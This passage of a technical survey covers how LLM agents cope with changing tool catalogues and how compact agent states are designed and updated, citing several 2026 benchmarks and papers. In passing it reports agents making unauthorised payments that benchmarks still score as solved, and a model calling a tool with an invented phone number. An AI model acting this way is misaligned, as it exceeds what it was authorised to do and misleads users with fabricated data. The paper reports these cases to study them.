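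The constant $\rho$ limits how quickly effects can change with distance. Under this assumption, the best policy for the current actions falls short of the best policy for all possible actions by at most $\gamma\rho\epsilon_k R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_k$ measures the gaps between available actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The guarantee is loose. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound equals $90\rho\epsilon_k R_{\max}$, but the values of any two policies differ by at most $20R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $\rho\epsilon_k$ is below about 0.22.

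Chandak and colleagues' method learns the hidden space from observed transitions and then improves the policy. They tested it on a maze with 256 possible moves and on two recommendation problems, one with 1,498 video tutorials and the other with 1,843 software tools. The agent received the actions in five equal batches. One version of the method did almost twice as well as restarting after every change or adding parameters for the new actions. Real tool catalogues also lose tools and gain ones unrelated to those they already have, but the experiments never removed an action, and the researchers don't expect the method to work when new actions are unrelated to old ones.

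### Testing agents on a changing catalogue

In *Δτ-Bench*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) use the fixed-version model to test language model agents. They built simulated services with working databases in 42 domains and wrote 1,588 tasks, of which 397 are for testing. A simulated user reveals the details of each task during a conversation. The same tasks run on six successive versions of the tool catalogue.

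The new versions change a tool's name, parameters or formats, split one tool into several, or merge several tools into one. The old tool may stay alongside its replacement or disappear. Automated checks ensure that every original capability remains available in some form, so an agent can't fail because a task has become impossible. Some versions also have incomplete or outdated tool descriptions.

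Over the catalogue's five updates, 776 tools appeared, 778 disappeared and 793 changed. A designer who monitors only the number of tools would miss nearly all of this, because the total went from 892 to 890.

GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best result, solving 42.3% of tasks. Without Codex, it solved 31.7%. The Codex agent's final tool set included 90% of the tools on the reference path, but only 20% of the tools in that set were on the path. These scores are weak evidence about adaptation, since a model tested this way has no memory of earlier versions. They mostly measure how well it handles a crowded, badly documented catalogue.

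The better evidence on adaptation comes from four methods that write instructions, called skills, based on earlier tasks. All four beat an agent without skills on the first version, but one of them, AutoSkill, did worse than that agent on the third and fifth versions. Qiao and colleagues then compared ways of maintaining a skill library, each starting from the same library. With DeepSeek-V3.2, average success was 33.9% when the library was left unchanged, 34.6% when it was rebuilt for each version and 36.8% when it was updated only where needed. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 39.6%, 39.0% and 40.8%. Targeted updates did best with both models, though the differences are small, and rebuilding used more resources.

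These success rates can include runs that violated constraints. A task counts as solved if the agent made all the required changes to the database, even if it also made others. A purchasing agent that placed the right order and then made an unauthorised payment would pass.

### Searching for tools and choosing them in advance

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepAgent*, make tool search one of four kinds of action, alongside thinking, calling a tool and compressing the record of the episode. The agent writes a query in plain language. The system converts the query $q$ and each tool's documentation $d_i$ into vectors, written $E(q)$ and $E(d_i)$, and returns the $k$ tools whose vectors are most similar to the query's:

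$$R(q) = \operatorname{top-}k_{\,i}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(E(q), E(d_i)\big).$$

The paper compares tasks where the agent receives the right tools with tasks where it has to find them. These are success rates in per cent for the trained 32-billion-parameter agent, next to the best fixed-workflow method using a model of the same size:

| Benchmark | DeepAgent, tools given | DeepAgent, tools searched for | Best fixed workflow, tools searched for |
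|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 69.0 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| TMDB (film data) | 89.0 | 55.0 | 31.0 |
| Spotify (music) | 75.4 | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| ToolHop | 51.3 | 40.6 | 29.0 |

Searching for tools as the need arises helps, but DeepAgent still scores 34 points lower on the film tasks when it has to search than when it is given the tools. A designer who already knows which tools a task needs should provide them.

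Search adds to the tools the agent knows about, but permissions still determine what it can do. If the purchasing agent searches the whole company's catalogue, it may find a payment tool meant for the payroll department. The designer should limit the index to tools with complete declarations and treat each search as an action with its own penalty.

The harness can also choose a small tool set for each recurring type of task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, define the best set for task type $c$ as

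$$E_c^\star = \arg\max_{E \subseteq \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{U}(c; p_\theta, E),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the full catalogue and $\mathcal{U}$ is the performance of the model $p_\theta$ when it has the tools in $E$. Even 15 tools have 32,768 subsets, so the method scores tools one at a time. It keeps the answer the model gave, removes one tool's output from the record and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. It averages this drop over many requests and keeps the highest-scoring tools.

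In one test, the catalogue grew from 30 to 240 tools while the tasks stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 34.5% when the model was given every tool, but stayed at 53.8% or higher with the selected sets. Extra tools do no harm to the best policy, which can ignore them, but they may harm a real model in practice. On a 15-tool benchmark, selection improved the results of all eight models tested by between 3.8 and 25 percentage points. However, eight of those 15 tools were distractors, which favours a method that removes tools.

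The score measures how much the model relied on a tool, whether or not the answer was right. It also has no term for constraints. A tool that checks suppliers for fraud might change one answer in a thousand and score close to zero, even though that answer matters most. The designer should mark such tools as permanent before automatic selection begins.

### Why a new tool can work without retraining

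In many older reinforcement learning systems, the policy has a separate output for each action. A new action then needs new parameters, and those parameters need training. A language model reads the tool declarations as part of its input, so its policy has the form

$$\pi\big(a_t \mid h_t, D(\mathcal{A}_t)\big),$$

where $h_t$ is the history and $D(\mathcal{A}_t)$ is the text of the current declarations. When the harness adds a declaration, the model can copy the new tool's name, fill in the arguments and produce a valid call with the parameters it already has. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) also gives the policy the available set as an input, but only for subsets of a known list.

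So the policy assigns probabilities to calls of the new tool, but these may be poor, because the declaration may omit the tool's delays, side effects or typical errors, and the model has received no reward for using the tool at the right time. Qiao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 did better as they narrowed its tools to the relevant, current ones. Also giving it the best sequence of tools brought no further improvement. Much of the remaining difficulty was in using the tools correctly.

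Compliance with constraints doesn't carry over either. If $C_v(\pi)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under version $v$, then $C_v(\pi) \le d$ does not imply $C_{v+1}(\pi) \le d$. For example, suppose a purchasing agent approves 40 of every 100 requests directly and sends the rest to a manager. If each approval has a 5% risk of producing an unauthorised payment, the agent makes two such payments per 100 requests on average. The company then adds a faster payment tool with a 15% risk, but the tool's description mentions only the speed. If the same model uses this tool for those 40 requests, the average rises to six.

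The text of a declaration also influences the policy directly, so a vendor can change an agent's behaviour by editing one sentence. A sensible default is to have the harness block new or edited tools until someone has filled in the fields from Section 2 and checked the effect on each cost.

### Signs that the tool set is out of date

Calls to withdrawn tools are easy to count if the harness logs them separately from calls with bad arguments. Calls to withdrawn tools usually come from an old copy of the tool list, an example in the prompt or the agent's own notes. Qiao and colleagues' system for managing skills deals with the notes by recording which tools each skill needs. It deactivates a skill when one of its tools disappears and restores the skill if the tool returns.

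Ignoring a new tool causes no errors, because the old way of doing the task still works. Qiao and colleagues measure this neglect on tasks that now have a shorter solution than before. A failed task scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest solution divided by the length of the agent's, capped at 1. If a new tool reduces a task from four calls to two and the agent still makes four, it scores 0.5. A team without known shortest solutions can rerun a sample of past tasks with the old tool hidden and compare the results. Sometimes the comparison will show that the agent was right to ignore the new tool.

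When a call keeps its syntax but changes its meaning, the change doesn't appear in the error log or the tool list. Suppose a manager reviews each day's approvals in the evening, before payments go out overnight. If `approve_purchase` starts paying immediately, the review continues but can no longer stop a payment. *Δτ-Bench* doesn't test for this, because its transformations change the interface and its edited descriptions don't change what the tools do. The designer can check for such changes by regularly running a fixed set of calls on a test copy of the system. The check has to compare the effects in the database, including their timing, because the tool may return the same message as before.

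## Deciding what the state must record

A policy chooses its action from the agent state, so it has to treat two histories alike whenever they lead to the same state. The designer determines which histories do so by choosing what the state records. If it records too little, situations that need different actions look the same. Recording too much makes almost every situation new, so earlier cases provide little evidence about what to do.

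### When a state is good enough

Let $\phi$ be the rule that turns a history $h$ into a state $\phi(h)$, and let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ after $h$ and acting as well as possible from then on. A state is sufficient for choosing an action if all the histories that share it have a best action in common.

Suppose the purchasing agent's value of 10 for an approval is an average over two equally common kinds of request, worth 8 and 12. Asking a manager lowers these values to 4 and 8. Approving is best for both kinds, so if value is all that matters, the state doesn't have to record which kind a request is.

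Researchers also use stricter conditions. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) summarises three from a 2006 framework by Li, Walsh and Littman. Each condition in the table below is weaker than the one above it and so allows a smaller set of states.

| What histories in the same state must share | What the state is then enough for |
|---|---|
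| The reward for every action and the probabilities of the next state | Predicting what follows, and evaluating any policy that uses the state |
| The value $Q^*$ of every action | Finding the best policy by solving the smaller problem |
| A best action | Carrying out a good policy that someone has already found |

The two kinds of purchase request have the same best action but different action values. Histories can also have the same action values while differing in the probabilities of what comes next. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) proves that solving the smaller problem, where such histories are merged into one state, still gives the best policy, even though the merged states lack the Markov property described in Section 1.

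### Full histories and short lists of facts

The full history is always a sufficient state because it discards nothing, but it almost never repeats. Hutter points out that a history gets longer at every step, so it can't recur within a run, and two conversations in free text hardly ever match word for word. An algorithm can't learn what usually follows a history by counting if it has seen that history only once. The language model also has to find the relevant facts again at every step in a growing text.

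When the state is a short list of facts, the same state recurs often, but the list may leave out something important. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) argues that a store of facts can replace a search agent's history without making the best policy worse, on the assumption that the store is "semantically sufficient". The argument depends mostly on that assumption, and a designer still has to find out whether it holds for a particular list.

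One test is to run the agent on the list alone. Chittepu and colleagues accept a state if the same model, given the state instead of the history, keeps at least a chosen share of its success rate. They don't require the model to take the same actions, because many tasks have several good solutions. Among the acceptable states, they look for one that takes up little of the model's input. The next section covers their method for updating such a state.

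This test does not require an estimate of $Q^*$, but its result applies only to the model tested, and it measures only success. If "success" means a completed order, a purchasing agent could pass with a state that omits whether the payment was authorised.

### Reading, counting, pricing and solving

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, use short states to avoid asking a model to make the same decision repeatedly. They call their agent a Bellman language model, after Richard Bellman, whose equation describes the best action in each state. They test it mainly on the simulated telephone support from *τ²-Bench*, described in Section 2. An agent there writes something different in every conversation, but it chooses among the same few actions based on the same few facts.

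The worked example is a customer who can't send picture messages. Three things can be wrong, alone or together: roaming is off while the customer is abroad, the phone is in aeroplane mode, or it is set to use only an old 2G network. The agent has one check for each fault, which also fixes the fault if it is present.

The first step is to convert each conversation into fields. Simple rules, such as text patterns, extract which checks the agent has made, what the customer reported and whether picture messages now work. Customers can phrase the fact that they are abroad in many ways, but the state records only the fact. With three checks, each either made or not, the record of checks has eight possible values.

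The next step is to count how often each fault occurred in past cases and to assign each check a penalty, here the number of turns it takes the customer. Vatsa and Eiers call this penalty a cost, but in the terms of Section 1 it is a reward with its sign reversed, because the solver minimises it instead of keeping it within a budget.

| Check | Past cases with the fault, out of 8 | Probability | Price in customer turns | Probability per turn |
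|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about travel (roaming) | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Aeroplane mode | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Network mode | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

The solution is to order the checks by probability per turn, highest first. This rule gives the best order when there is a single fault and approximates it when there can be several, but with three checks it is easy to compare all six orders. A conversation ends once the customer's last fault is fixed. In the order shown in the table, the four customers with the network fault take 4 turns each, the three whose only fault is roaming take 1 each, and the remaining customer takes 2, for a total of 21 turns.

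The other five orders take between 22 and 30 turns. Swapping the last two checks adds only one turn. Asking about travel last takes the most turns, because each of the six customers with roaming off then needs 4 turns, for a total of 24 before counting the other two customers.

The last step is to run the solution in a controller, a program around the model. If the state determines what to send, the controller sends a prepared message or a tool call without using the model. If the rules can't parse what the customer says, or the conversation reaches a state that isn't on the list, the model writes the reply from the whole conversation. A missing state therefore adds one model call. Misreading the state is worse, because the controller may send the wrong message.

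The real telephone workflow has 14 checks, which allow 16,384 combinations of checks made and not made. Because the controller's policy makes the checks in a fixed order, the state can record just the next check instead of the whole combination. The only other things it has to record are the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, and anything that prevents a fix, such as a locked SIM card.

### What grouping can cost

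In practice, histories in the same state rarely have exactly the same action values. Vatsa and Eiers measure the difference with a number $\varepsilon$. For any two histories $h$ and $h'$ in the same state, and for every action $a$, they require

$$|Q^*(h,a) - Q^*(h',a)| \le \varepsilon.$$

In their version $Q^*$ is the expected price of finishing the task, so lower is better. Suppose a policy averages $Q^*$ over the histories in each state, using any weights, and takes the action with the lowest average. Its expected total price $V^\pi$ then satisfies

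$$V^{\pi}(h_0) \le V^*(h_0) + 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[N],$$

where $h_0$ is the starting point, $V^*$ is the lowest possible expected price and $N$ is the number of decisions the policy makes. The loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ per decision.

The factor of 2 arises because the average can underestimate the turns that follow the chosen action by up to $\varepsilon$ and overestimate those that follow the best action by up to $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2 turns. After 90% of the histories in a state, check A leads to 12 more turns and check B to 11. After the other 10%, A leads to 10 and B to 13. The averages are 11.8 for A and 11.2 for B, so the policy always chooses B. After the 10% of histories where A is better, B takes 3 more turns than A, which is within the limit of 4.

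The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. Approving and asking each differ in value by 4 between the two kinds of purchase request, so the bound allows a loss of 8 per decision. The actual loss is 0 because approving is best for both kinds.

The guarantee also assumes that the policy averages the true action values, which nobody knows in a real workflow. A designer would normally estimate rewards and transition probabilities for the grouped states and solve that smaller problem. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that the loss can then be as large as $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $200\varepsilon$, whereas a loss of $2\varepsilon$ at every decision would total $20\varepsilon$. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10 in total, so the $200\varepsilon$ bound is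 informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05.

### Splitting and merging states

Vatsa and Eiers derive a rule for improving a first draft of the states. The designer splits a state if the conversations in it keep needing different actions, and merges two states if they never lead to different actions, until there is nothing left to split or merge.

To apply the rule, the designer has to know which action a conversation needed, but logs record only what happened after the action the agent took. Splitting a state requires enough cases of each kind to distinguish a real difference from chance. The rule also can't split a state by a fact the designer didn't think to record.

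Merging has a less obvious risk, which Hutter demonstrates with a small example. The agent is in either a good or a poor situation, and only the immediate reward counts:

| Action | Reward in the good situation | Reward in the poor situation | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/6 | Always poor |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | Good or poor, equally likely |

Action A is better in both situations, so under the rule we would merge them. But an agent that always takes A is always in the poor situation and earns 1/6 per step, while one that always takes B earns 1/4 on average. Someone who solves the merged problem from these averages will choose B, which is wrong in both situations. The averages mislead because the two agents act under different conditions.

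The mistake can't happen if the merged histories also have the same value under the best policy. If their values differ, the designer should solve the problem again after each merge and check that the chosen actions haven't changed.

### When to stop collecting conversations

The method collects conversations until new ones stop adding states. Vatsa and Eiers choose the stopping point with the rule of three, a standard statistical result. If the last $n$ conversations contained no new state, then with 95% confidence fewer than about $3/n$ of future conversations will contain one.

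If a share $p$ of conversations reached a new state, the chance of seeing $n$ in a row without one would be $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A designer who is willing to send 2% of conversations back to the model because they reach a new state can therefore stop after 150 in a row without one.

The rule assumes that the designer fixed $n$ in advance, so the 95% is only approximate if the designer checks after every conversation. It also assumes that future conversations come from the same mix as past ones. If a company opens a new office or changes its suppliers, the count has to start again. The rule limits only how often new states appear, so it doesn't help if the worst mistakes happen in those rare states.

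In the telephone data, the count of states levelled off while everything more detailed kept growing. Vatsa and Eiers replayed 1,721 training conversations and counted the distinct values of three records:

| Record | Distinct values | New values near the end |
|---|---|---|
| State used for decisions | 69 | None in the last 179 conversations |
| Same state plus every check made | 2,664 | In 59 of the last 100 |
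| Agent's messages | 18,254 | In 99 of the last 100 |

With $n = 179$, the rule gives a limit of 1.7%. In the test conversations with models working on their own, 2 of 965 (0.2%) reached a new state. However, $n$ depends partly on the order of the conversations. In 200 random orders, its median was 176, but it mostly ranged from 18 to 677, which would give limits from 17% down to 0.4%.

Changing the agent also changes the mix of conversations. With thinking mode on and a checklist in its prompt, the open-weights model Qwen3.8-27B reached a state missing from the training data in 24 of its 114 conversations. A designer who replaces the model should therefore test again for new states, even if the customers stay the same.

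### Facts the agent can't see

Some decisions depend on facts the agent can't observe, such as whether a test failed because of a new bug or by chance. The state can include a belief about those facts. Vatsa and Eiers compared solvers that track a belief with one that treats the most likely value as certain. In triaging failed software tests at Mozilla, the solver without a belief cost \$32.79 per failure, and the one that planned over beliefs cost \$14.16. In telephone support, a fixed order of checks did about as well as planning over beliefs, probably because each check both finds and repairs its fault.

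In a simulation of coding tasks, the best policy that used only observed facts took 29.9 minutes per task. Adding a belief about the hidden facts reduced this to 27.9 minutes, and a policy that could see the hidden facts took 18.8. A language model wrote the simulated world and its probabilities, so these figures are weak evidence about real coding.

A rough version of the belief may be enough for the decision. At Mozilla, an engineer's check takes 15 minutes, ignoring a real bug wastes two hours, and withdrawing a good change wastes one hour. Once further tests aren't worth running, the best choice is to ignore the failure if the probability of a bug is below 0.125, withdraw the change if it is above 0.75, and ask an engineer in between. Estimating a probability of 0.5 as 0.3 doesn't affect this choice, but estimating 0.7 as 0.8 means withdrawing a change that an engineer should have checked,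 which wastes only about three minutes on average. The second test for when to stop collecting data is therefore whether the estimates near these thresholds have stopped changing.

### How well the short states worked

For telephone support, Vatsa and Eiers built three controllers in turn. They froze each one before drawing its test tasks at random, and registered the analysis publicly before seeing any result. These are the numbers of tasks solved out of 114, for Qwen3.8-27B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5:

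| Test set | Qwen alone | Qwen with controller | Opus alone | Opus with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 94 | 111 | 114 |
| Second | 31 | 102 | 111 | 113 |
| Third | 33 | 109 | 110 | 112 |

On the third test set, model calls per conversation fell from 20.9 to 1.5 for Qwen and from 16.9 to 0.25 for Opus. The improvement from 94 to 109 came partly from correcting mistakes found in earlier tests, though each new controller was tested on new tasks.

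On the second test set, the controller solved 90 of the 114 tasks without a language model, which is strong evidence that the few facts it records are nearly sufficient for this job. Qwen solved 102 tasks with the solved order, 103 with the order in the support guide and 97 with a random order, so the order of the checks hardly mattered. When Qwen failed on its own, it had usually handed the customer to a human while there were still checks to try, so most of the benefit came from keeping an accurate list of checks and working through it.

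Telling the model what to do also helped. Qwen solved 69 of the same tasks with the checklist in its prompt, and 99 with the exact wording of every message. It still needed about 20 model calls per conversation, compared with 4.9 when the controller carried out the policy.

The choice of fields also helped with unfamiliar faults. The state records which of the support guide's checks remain, so the agent still checks for a fault missing from the training data, though only after the other checks. On 60 tasks with such faults, each attempted three times, Qwen's success rate rose from 67.2% to 97.8%.

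One weakness of all these telephone tests is that language models played the customers. Real customers may describe their problems in more varied ways, which would make it harder to determine the state with simple rules. With simulated customers, the rules were right about whether the problem was fixed on 95.7% of turns, and most of their errors classified a failure as a fix. Another weakness is that nearly all the test tasks came from one generator with 19 types of fault.

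Results outside telephone support were mixed. On a benchmark for ordering stock, the solved policy scored 0.625 without using a model, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. However, the researchers had looked at results on the same benchmark while developing the policy. On the Mozilla failures, a simple rule of rerunning the test once and then asking an engineer cost \$13.23, slightly less than the solved policy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The controllers didn't improve results on two retail benchmarks.

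The method helped least on SymPy, a mathematics library for which the agent had to write repairs to real code. Most of the work was writing new code, so the state determined what to do on only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns, compared with 98% for Opus in telephone support. The agent succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts with the controller and 14 without it, which was not a significant difference. It also succeeded in 19 with a rule that stopped it at its first passing test. Before building anything, a designer can estimate how much the method could help by replaying a draft of the state over existing logs and counting the turns on which it would determine what to do.

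Vatsa and Eiers chose the state fields by hand, and a coding agent wrote the reading rules under their direction. The solver then found a policy for those states. When they call a decision optimal, they mean only for the states and estimates they gave the solver. The method does not find the best set of states, which they leave as an open problem.

### A digital twin of the agent

A few months earlier, Yang, Lozano and colleagues at IBM (2026) took a similar approach in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, for an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent's observations and the text it writes have no practical limit, while a company may have only a few hundred records of past runs. The researchers therefore map the history to one of a finite set of states, and the agent's text to one of a finite set of actions. They call the result a digital-twin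 MDP.

In their case an action is the choice of which component to investigate next. They compared three designs for the state:

| Design | What the state records |
|---|---|
| By name | For each component: normal, failing because of another fault, or the source of the failure |
| By name and type | The same for each pair of name and type, such as a service and the container it runs in |
| By position | Distances in the network between the first symptom and the components now thought to be failing |

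A finite set of states can still be very large. The first design has 20 components with three values each, which gives about 3.5 billion states. The training data contained 12,079 turns from 819 runs, too few to fill in a table by counting, so the researchers trained neural networks that can generalise from one state to similar ones.

Tests of the resulting policies covered six fault scenarios, with 15 runs of each. The agent did significantly better than the original when states were based on name and type or on position. The improvement with names alone was not significant. The two better designs performed about equally, even though the one based on position recorded far fewer features, so choosing useful facts seems to matter more than recording many. Six scenarios are too few to rank the designs with confidence, and another language model judged the diagnoses.

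States based on position can also describe components that weren't in the training data. Similarly, a purchasing agent's state should record whether the company has paid a supplier before without a dispute, and not only the supplier's ID number, so that the agent can apply what it has learned to a supplier it has never dealt with.

Yang and colleagues also give the policy less control than Vatsa and Eiers do. The language model still runs the investigation, while the policy suggests components in the prompt, removes unpromising ones or changes their order. If the state omits something important, the model can still find it in the history and ignore a bad suggestion, but it may also ignore good ones. In an early version of the SymPy experiment, the coding agent followed only 6.5% of the controller's suggestions to stop.

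### The state of the purchasing agent

These ideas lead to a short state for the purchasing agent:

| Fact | Why the agent needs it |
|---|---|
| Whether the request is open, and its latest version | Determines whether the agent can approve or decline it |
| Whether the request has a responsible manager | Determines whether the agent can ask one |
| Which tools are working | The agent may have to use its second choice |
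| Anything that predicts an unauthorised payment | Can change the best action once there is a budget for such payments |

The last fact shows that whether a state is sufficient depends on the rest of the specification. If value is the only objective, approving is best whenever it is possible, so a warning about a supplier does not change the decision. Under a budget, the same warning can change which requests should go to a manager. Section 9 calculates how much this finer state is worth and discusses whether the state should also record the remaining budget.

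A company that later adds a budget will therefore have to revise what the agent's state records, even if the tools and requests stay the same. It can do this from its own records only if it stored the full histories, including facts the agent didn't need at the time.

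## Building the state while the agent runs

Once the designer has chosen what the state records, something has to keep it up to date. At each step, an update function combines the old agent state with the last action and the new observation:

$$s_t = U(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The function takes the old state instead of the full history because, as Chittepu and colleagues point out, an update that reads the full history requires the agent to keep it, and the state is meant to make that unnecessary.

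If an update discards a fact, the agent can get it back only by looking it up again. The state therefore has to hold what later updates will need as well as what the present choice needs. Suppose the purchasing agent should turn to a manager after three failed attempts to pay. After one failure, the best action is still to try again, so a state built only for the present choice could leave the failure out. The agent would then keep retrying, because its count of failures would never reach three.

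### How the agent's actions shape its state

Two agents with the same update function can start with the same request and reach different states if only one of them consults the supplier registry. Saving a note also changes the state, since it affects what the model can read later. Other calls make earlier observations outdated, as when the purchasing agent approves a request it had previously observed to be open.

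This makes it hard to judge an update separately from the policy. A log contains only the states that the agent reached with its own lookups, and a better policy may reach others. A lookup earns no reward by itself, so it is worth making only if its result can change a decision. For the purchasing agent, that requires a budget that limits unauthorised payments.

### Four kinds of update

| Update | What it discards | Extra work | Typical failure |
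|---|---|---|---|
| Append everything | Nothing | None, but the input keeps growing | The model overlooks a fact or relies on an old one |
| Summarise in words | Whatever the summariser considers unimportant | Calls to a model | The summary omits a detail that matters later |
| Keep an explicit belief | Replaced values and facts irrelevant to the task | Calls to a model, often several per step | The model records something false or contradictory |
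| Run a fixed program | Everything without a field | Almost none | A tool's wording changes, or a fact has no field |

Summarising the history doesn't reliably beat appending to it. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of managing the history. On LOCA-Bench, a set of long tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus solved 43.6% of tasks with the raw history, 49.9% with ACON, which compresses the history under learned guidelines, and only 17.3% with PACE, which varies how much detail it keeps. On medical diagnosis with GLM-5.3, none of the four existing alternatives in the comparison beat the raw history.

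### Keeping what the current stage needs

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, train one model both to choose actions and to decide what to remember. The name stands for progress-aware belief update, although the state contains no probabilities. It has five parts:

- the user's request;
- the current stage of the task, in words, such as finding an object;
- the actions the agent has already tried at this stage;
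- the actions now available, taken from the text of the observation;
- saved observations.

The agent always sees the newest observation. In a single call, the model decides whether to save it, whether the current stage is complete and what to do next. The state drops the details of attempts from earlier stages and any observations the model doesn't save. It keeps a list of failed attempts because an agent that knew only its current stage might repeat a mistake.

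To create training data, another language model reviewed successful runs and marked the essential actions, the stages and the observations needed for later steps. Where the original agent had taken an unhelpful action, the training example replaced it with the next essential action.

On eight environments from the AgentGym collection, the trained agent completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier method trained on the same runs. It took 9.5 steps on average, against 13.0 for the best earlier method that reported steps. But the compact state explains only part of this gain. In a separate test on ALFWorld, the simulated household from Section 1, a small model trained on full histories and the original actions succeeded in 48.5% of tasks. Keeping the full histories but training on better actions raised this to 84.5%. Switching to the compact state then raised it to 90.0%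 and halved the number of input tokens. These figures suggest that a designer who can improve either the training actions or the state should start with the actions.

Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the state to see which ones mattered. In the household tasks, the agent needed its past actions more than its past observations. In TextCraft, where agents follow crafting recipes, the reverse was true. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, it needed both its guesses and the feedback on them.

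### Writing the belief down

If the designer knows all the probabilities of a POMDP, the exact update for a belief is

$$b_t(s') \propto O(o_t \mid s', a_{t-1}) \sum_s T(s, a_{t-1}, s')\, b_{t-1}(s),$$

where $O$ is the probability of the observation and $\propto$ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The sum predicts where the last action has led, and $O$ gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation.

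Nobody can write down $O$ for every reply an employee might send, so Luo and colleagues' framework, PoS (progression of states), has a language model maintain a written belief. The belief lists the relevant objects and people, their conditions and the relations between them, with a source and a level of confidence for each condition and relation. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and what it still has to do. The agent works on one of these gaps at each step.

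The agent first writes a candidate update. A separate call to the same model checks it for internal contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with the evidence. The agent then revises the update before saving it.

PoS also measures whether the agent is stuck. Over a window of recent steps, let $P$ be the share of the initial gaps of one kind that remain open, $S$ the share of steps without progress and $R$ the rate at which the relevant facts repeat. The health score is

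$$H = 1 - \max_{\text{kinds of gap}} \big[P \max(S, R)\big].$$

If every question stayed open and four of the last five steps made no progress, $H$ would be at most 0.2. When the score falls to a set threshold, PoS adds an instruction suited to the problem, such as to break out of a loop or find new evidence.

With Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS raised success on ALFWorld to 88.8%, compared with 72.4% for the best alternative and 62.7% for the raw history. Without the consistency check it reached only 73.9%, so writing the belief down without checking it gave little advantage over the best alternative there. With the stronger GLM-5.3, PoS led the best alternative by 1.5 points. Its advantage was more stable on RCA-100, a benchmark for diagnosing software failures, where it led by about 9 to 11 points with all three models tested.

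On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used 5.06 times as many tokens as the raw history, mostly to maintain and check the belief. This may be reasonable for an investigation that takes an engineer hours, but not for a routine task such as ordering printer paper.

### Running a fixed program

Chittepu and colleagues instead search for an ordinary Python program that performs the update. A language model proposes changes to candidate programs, and the search runs the agent with each candidate. Each candidate must pass the success test from Section 4, with the share set at 90%, and the agent must read fewer tokens with it than with a simple starting program.

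The search produces a separate program for each type of task. These are some of the results on new tasks, with the average number of input tokens per step in brackets:

| Task | Full history | Learned program | Language model summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 100% (281) | 96% (82) | 94% (211) |
| Heat and place | 74% (555) | 85% (172) | 63% (256) |
| Place two objects | 90% (430) | 86% (402) | 83% (245) |
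| Classification (science) | 50% (395) | 44% (169) | 50% (246) |
| Forces (science) | 42% (394) | 75% (412) | 33% (265) |

The token counts for summaries leave out the extra calls needed to write them. The program needs no such calls.

The program for picking up and placing an object records the agent's location, the places it has searched and what it is holding. When the agent finds the object, the program deletes the list of places still to search. The programs for two objects and for forces are 10 and 18 lines long. Both just keep the last 40 steps, so the search found no compact state for those tasks.

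The apparent gain on forces is noise. Episodes there last at most 40 steps, so the program discards nothing, and the agent with the full history scored anywhere from 42% to 92% in repeated runs. Across all ten task types and three runs, the learned programs scored 1.7 percentage points higher than the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3). An agent that saw only recent history, cut to about the same length as the program's state, scored 10 points lower, so choosing the right facts mattered as well as reading less.

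Engineers can read these programs and see exactly what they discard. But many of the rules match fixed phrases in the simulator's text, such as "you arrive at". A vendor who rewords a tool's result could break such a rule without causing an error, so engineers need to retest the programs whenever a tool changes.

### Acting on what the state contains

A correct state doesn't guarantee a correct action. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B requests that lacked a required value. It mentioned the missing value in 95% of its responses but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one case it concluded that it should ask for a phone number and then called the tool with an invented one.

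Their training data cover five conditions, shown here with examples for the purchasing agent:

| Condition | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to act | It has all the information and a working tool | Make the call |
| User information needed | The delivery address is missing | Ask the employee |
| Lookup needed | The supplier's status is unknown | Read the registry |
| Infeasible | No available tool can make the payment | Explain that it can't do this |
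| Finished | The payment record already exists | Stop |

The second row assumes the tool for asking employees that the purchasing agent still lacks.

Lu and colleagues took recorded tasks and edited one condition at a time. Where possible, they paired each of the other four conditions with a version of the same task that was ready to act. The model then earned a reward for completing the task and a second reward for text that suited its current condition better than the paired one. For a token $y$, the second reward is

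$$r = \operatorname{clip}\big(\log \pi_0(y \mid h, z) - \log \pi_0(y \mid \tilde h, \tilde z),\, -1,\, 1\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the current and paired contexts, and $z$ and $\tilde z$ describe suitable behaviour in each. The formula leaves out the earlier text of the response, which is the same in both terms. The clip keeps the result between $-1$ and 1. A token with probability 0.30 in the current condition and 0.15 in the paired one earns about 0.69.

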